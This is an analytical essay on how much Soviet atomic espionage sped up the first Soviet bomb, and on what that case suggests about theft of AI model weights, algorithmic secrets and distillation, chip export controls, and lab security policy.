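Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* gives the best-known estimate, that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. This implies that espionage saved roughly two to three years. Holloway bases the estimate on the strength of Soviet physics, radiochemistry and engineering. It is an informed judgment by a leading historian of the project, but he does not derive it from a detailed timetable.

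In *Dark Sun*, Rhodes credits the intelligence from 1943 alone with saving two years. This seems too high, because the Smyth Report publicly disclosed in August 1945 that plutonium worked. The Soviets therefore learned this from spies at most two years early, and Kurchatov's laboratory was too small in those years to make much use of the information.

Many short accounts say espionage saved "one to two years", usually without a source. The figure may go back to the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which concluded in 1951 that four spies had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. The committee knew which secrets the spies had access to, but very little about how the Soviets had used that information.

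In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin doubts that the Soviets saved any time, because they spent so much effort checking what they had stolen. He grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty". He usually avoids saying what would have happened without spies, but he told the Carnegie Council that the Soviets would probably have built the bomb "in not much longer". His point about checking has limits, because it is usually quicker to check a correct answer than to find one, and the physicists did much of their checking while waiting for plutonium.

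Khariton and Smirnov's *The Khariton version* defends the scientists against intelligence veterans who had claimed the bomb as their own achievement. But in a passage Kruglov quotes, Khariton says intelligence saved time and helped the scientists avoid a failure at the first test. Barkovsky, who might have been expected to exaggerate the spies' role, also said they had saved time but had not played the most important part.

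The historian Alexei Kojevnikov argues that stolen data let Khariton's team skip some of the experiments for measuring critical mass, in which physicists brought pieces of fissile material close to a chain reaction. Such experiments took time at Los Alamos and killed two scientists there.

### When a stolen design saves time

These estimates differ partly because a bomb needs both plutonium and a working design, so a stolen design saves time only if the country's own design would have been ready after the plutonium. The example below uses invented dates, except for the actual test in August 1949, and assumes that the stolen design is always ready before the plutonium.

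| Case | Plutonium ready without espionage | Own design ready | Bomb without espionage | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | August 1949 | August 1951 | August 1951 | Two years |
| B | August 1949 | August 1950 | August 1950 | One year |
| C | August 1949 | January 1949 | August 1949 | None |
| D | August 1950 | January 1949 | August 1950 | One year |

In cases A to C, espionage provides only the design. In case C this saves the designers a lot of work, but the bomb is finished no sooner because the plutonium isn't ready. In case D espionage also speeds up plutonium production, for example by warning of a problem with the reactor. This saves a year, even though the country's own design would have been ready early.

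The Soviet project had to wait for plutonium. Reed and Kramish report that there was enough for a bomb by the end of June 1949 and that deliveries continued until August. Assembly tests began on 18 August, 11 days before the explosion. The time saved by espionage therefore depends on how long after August 1949 the scientists would have needed to finish a design of their own.

The best evidence of how much time the spies saved is RDS-2, the first bomb of Soviet design, which was tested on 24 September 1951. It was half the diameter and two-thirds the weight of RDS-1, and it produced twice the explosive power with less fissile material. This shows that Soviet designers could improve on the American model about two years after copying it, which fits case A and Holloway's estimate. The evidence is inconclusive, however, because without an American design to copy, they could have started on their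 own design sooner and settled for something cruder. They would also have lacked the experience of building and testing RDS-1, which taught them a great deal.

The plutonium problem points to a similar delay. Flerov and a colleague had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, so Soviet physicists would have known to look for the same effect in plutonium. But the chemical plant received its first fuel from the production reactor only on 22 December 1948. If the designers had been planning a gun-type bomb until then, they would have had to start on implosion in 1949. Los Alamos, with a far larger concentration of experts, needed about a year to make the same change. A Soviet bomb would then have been ready in 1950 or 1951. Espionage therefore seems more likely to have saved one to two years than none or three.

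Stolen designs could also be wrong. In 1948 Fuchs sent Moscow an American scheme for a hydrogen bomb, and the leadership set up two groups to study such weapons. Only Zeldovich's group received the intelligence, while Sakharov worked in the other. The Soviets tested Sakharov's design first, in August 1953, and American physicists abandoned the scheme Fuchs had described.

### The Korean War

Even a gain of less than a year could have mattered if the bomb changed what Stalin was willing to risk. Stalin had refused to support the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, in an invasion of South Korea, but he agreed in early 1950. The war began on 25 June, ten months after the Soviet test. If espionage saved more than ten months, then without it the Soviet Union would not have tested a bomb before the war began.

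Gordin told the Carnegie Council that a lot of evidence points to the Soviet atomic test as a major motive for North Korea's attack on South Korea, although the question is unclear without the North Korean archives. A Soviet account of Stalin's talks with Kim in April 1950 supports him, since it records Stalin mentioning the Soviet bomb as one reason the Americans were likely to stay out.

But the bomb had little military value at that point. Stalin had used his only one in the test, and the weapons plant at Sarov did not deliver its first three until late 1951. He had also turned Kim down again in September 1949, almost four weeks after the test. Between that refusal and his approval, the communists won the civil war in China, and the American secretary of state publicly left South Korea outside the line the United States promised to defend. A delay of a year or two in the Soviet bomb would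 have removed one of Stalin's arguments in April 1950 but left these others.

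## What does the case show about stolen AI weights and secrets?

### Who draws the comparison

People who compare AI with the atomic bomb usually think of the Manhattan Project, not the Soviet one. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a manifesto urging the United States to lock down its leading AI companies before China stole their work. His main example of useful secrecy was from 1940, when Leo Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, whose own measurement was wrong, chose heavy water instead, which set their project back.

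Harris and Harris (2025), in *America’s Superintelligence Project*, credit Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI into the mainstream. They work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, and interviewed more than 100 specialists about how such a project could work. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, so the United States has no real lead until it secures them. In the scenario that worries them most, China waits until an American company is close to building an AI far more capable than people, then steals the model, sabotages the company and finishes the work itself.

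AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* uses Los Alamos, with its fences, separated working groups and monitored mail, as its model of secrecy. It does not mention that at least four Soviet spies worked there. Los Alamos was about as closed as a laboratory of that size could be, yet the design of the implosion bomb reached Moscow from two separate sources.

Arguments that start from the Soviet spies are rarer and more specific. The main one is that spies can take an idea abroad more easily than an industry, so theft should matter more if AI advances through a few key insights than if it advances through ever larger training runs. In Congress, newer examples have replaced the Soviet case. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese AI to Huawei's telecom equipment and DJI's drones, which spread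 through the American market before the U.S. government reacted.

### What there is to steal

| | Soviet atomic project | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product | No bombs, and less than a milligram of uranium-235 | Model weights, the file of numbers that constitutes a trained model |
| Design | The implosion bomb, some reactor data | Algorithmic secrets, or unpublished methods for training better or cheaper models |
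| Scarce input | Uranium, and the plants that turned it into plutonium | Compute, or chips and time on them |
| Tacit knowledge | Plutonium chemistry and metalwork | Judgment about which methods and data are worth a large training run |
| Open to outsiders | The Smyth Report | Published papers, and the answers of models on public sale |

Stolen model weights differ from anything Soviet spies obtained because they are a finished product. The spies brought plans, and the Soviet Union then needed four years to make the plutonium. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it as soon as they had suitable chips.

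Weights also differ from bombs in that they can help make their successors, because AI now does part of the research at AI companies. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) discusses an estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the past year's speedup in research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Tadepalli thinks the true share is below half, since Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more compute. Even at that lower share, a thief could gain research labor along with the model.

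A country that stole an AI model's weights would learn less than the Soviets did. By the time the Soviets tested RDS-1, they had built the reactor and the chemical plant themselves, and they could go on to make better bombs. Weights do not contain the methods used to train them. A country that stole only the weights could use and adapt the model, but would still have to work out how to train the next one.

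The value of stolen weights also depends on their use. A model loses much of its commercial value when the leading developer releases a better one, but it can remain dangerous as a tool for breaking into computer networks as long as its targets have weaknesses it can find. Similarly, the first Soviet bombs could destroy a city even though the Americans had better designs by then.

Algorithmic secrets are closer to what Fuchs and Hall delivered. Some could probably fit in a short document, as the news that plutonium needed implosion did. Others are harder to pass on, such as a researcher's sense of which experiments are promising or an engineer's experience in keeping thousands of chips working on one training run. A rival can acquire some of that skill by hiring people away, which the Soviet Union could hardly do with the staff of Los Alamos.

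### Chips and uranium

Groves's uranium blockade failed because the Soviets found ore that he did not control. Chips are much easier to control than ore because they have to be manufactured, and only a few companies have the machines and skills to make the best ones. Harris and Harris note that most AI chips are made in Taiwan. They also cite the chief executive of the Chinese company DeepSeek, who named American export controls on chips as the main limit on Chinese AI.

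A partial chip blockade also keeps slowing an AI developer down, because the developer continually needs more and better chips. The uranium blockade could not stop the first Soviet bomb once the country had enough uranium for its first production reactor. But China's electronics industry is far stronger than the Soviet uranium industry was in 1945. Harris and Harris wrote in 2025 that Huawei and the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT were making progress in replacing foreign parts.

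Better methods can weaken chip controls by reducing the compute a given model needs. Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. An anonymous forum commenter, backslashN (2026), pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this is a problem for some proposed international agreements, which assume that governments could let algorithmic methods spread freely because they would be watching every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If strong models need less compute than expected, smaller, unmonitored clusters could be enough. Another commenter replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest ones may have used more.

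Chip controls are therefore more likely to succeed than uranium denial was if the aim is to keep a rival's total computing power well below the leader's. They are less likely to stop the rival from training one strong model or running a stolen one.

### Scale or ideas

Kaplan's article is also relevant to the argument that theft matters less if AI progress comes mainly from scale. He writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. If he is right, much of the leaders' advantage is knowledge, so by the same argument spying is now a serious threat.

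Some of Kaplan's figures show how much models can improve without better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equal at predicting text. But their scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index rose from 130 to 133 to 140, because the company had improved the later stage, in which models learn by solving problems and getting feedback.

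Still, "algorithmic progress" may not consist of secrets that a spy could steal. The basic idea of that later stage is public. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper article, notes that Anthropic has not disclosed which new methods it used or how much each one contributed. The gains might come from a few ideas as important as implosion, or from hundreds of small adjustments that would be hard to copy without the people who made them.

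Ideas and scale are also hard to separate. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which ideas work. And some methods help only large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A thief with few chips would get little from such a method. The Soviet project had a similar problem before 1945, when Kurchatov had excellent intelligence but a laboratory too small to use it.

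### The evidence of theft

The clearest public case is Linwei Ding's. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The documents he took described the chips and software in Google's AI data centers, which makes them more like plans for the Soviet plutonium works than plans for the bomb. The verdict did not establish that the documents improved any Chinese model.

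Claims that spies have stolen model weights rest on weaker evidence. Harris and Harris report that unnamed employees of AI companies told them foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and that people at one company joked that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab". In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Their testimony about the threat is informed, but it does not prove any particular theft.

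The American government has made more specific accusations about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs without access to its weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling leading American models. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) quotes the agencies calling the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". The House Homeland Security Committee says Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the outputs. The committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

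The Smyth Report is the nearest parallel to distillation in the Soviet case, though not a close one. The United States chose to release it and could not control who learned from it. But Groves decided what went into the report, while an AI company sells answers to millions of customers and has to identify the few who are collecting them to train a rival model.

Estimating how much distillation has helped China is as hard as estimating how many years Fuchs saved Stalin. American companies can see some of the suspicious requests to their models but not how Chinese laboratories use the answers. The congressional committee that estimated the spies' effect in 1951 had the same difficulty. For example, Harris and Harris cite DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, as proof that China is making significant progress of its own, while AI Frontiers reports OpenAI's suggestion that DeepSeek distilled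 it from an OpenAI model. Both claims could be partly true.

The House report also concludes that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind American ones in cybersecurity. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that the newest model from the Chinese developer Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But this comparison covers only one skill and measures the time between public announcements, and either company may have had its model for some time before announcing it.

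### What an eight-month lead is worth

Suppose a country is eight months behind the leader and steals both the leader's newest weights and the methods behind them. It catches up at once, but then progresses at half the leader's speed because it has fewer chips, just as it would have without the theft.

| Months after the theft | Leader's progress since the theft | Thief's progress since the theft | Thief's lag | Lag without the theft |
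|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Suppose a thief starts eight months behind the leader, catches up through a single theft, and then progresses at half the leader's pace. Measured in months of progress at the leader's pace, the thief is three months behind after six months and eight months behind again after 16, though still eight months ahead of where it would have been without the theft. A thief who could steal again every six months would never be more than three months behind, so a continuing leak, such as the material Fuchs passed on for eight years, matters much more than a single one.

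Tadepalli models the speed of software progress as proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this equation, a thief with as much research labor as the leader needs about 21 percent of the leader's compute to reach the assumed half speed. But if AI does all the research, the labor also requires chips. Cutting chips then reduces both terms, and the thief needs half the leader's compute to go half as fast. Chip controls would therefore slow a thief more as AI takes over more of the research.

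A month's lead may also represent more progress than it used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that a measure of how well OpenAI's models predict text has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. On that measure, an eight-month lead today equals almost five years of progress at the old rate. But improvement on tests of what models can do has not sped up as much, so this is probably an upper estimate.

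### Securing the labs without relying on secrecy

The case for tighter security is that a lead of months can be valuable even if the rival is certain to catch up. Gaining less than a year was enough for the Soviet Union to hold its first test before the Korean War, though this may not have decided Stalin's choice. In AI, a lead also gives a company time to test a model and fix its faults before a competitor forces it to move on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI companies to slow down together. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that opponents fear a slowdown would help China. Theft strengthens their objection, because if the leader in the example above halved its own speed, the thief would stay level with it indefinitely.

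Game theory partly supports this case. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in *Racing to the Precipice* that an AI race is most dangerous when the competitors are hostile, know about each other's progress and are closely matched. Espionage tends to create all three conditions. But a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe shows that a close race can sometimes be safer, because a rival that is far behind may see cutting corners on safety as its only chance of winning.

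Protecting weights from the most capable intelligence services would be expensive. AI Frontiers describes five security levels from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Only the highest is meant to stop such services, and it would involve isolated buildings, vetted hardware and constant monitoring of staff. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, says that only the small groups working directly with the weights would need to face these restrictions. This makes weights easier to protect than algorithmic secrets, which many more researchers have to know to do their jobs.

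The other reading starts from Holloway's estimate that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spies. If a capable rival will soon have the technology anyway, a government should use the time to prepare its defenses or negotiate limits, rather than plan on keeping the technology to itself. This applies at least as well to China, which was much better supplied with AI researchers and computing power at the start than the Soviet Union was with uranium.

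Secrecy also does harm. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of American nuclear secrecy, warns in *Restricted Data* (2021) that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast", and that they may not even stop the technology from spreading. AI companies already keep information from the public for competitive reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the outside evaluators had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check most of the reasons for them.

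When OpenAI published its text-prediction figures, it revealed how fast it is moving but not how. The Smyth Report gave away much more, including which industrial processes had worked. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

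Vetting staff by nationality could be the most damaging measure. AI Frontiers cites a count in which nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China, so strict rules would exclude many of the people American companies depend on. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some speakers at a House hearing in June 2026 warned against broad measures aimed at China. The United States made this mistake in 1955, when it deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who went on to lead China's missile program. Officials had accused him of communist ties but had not proved that he was a spy.
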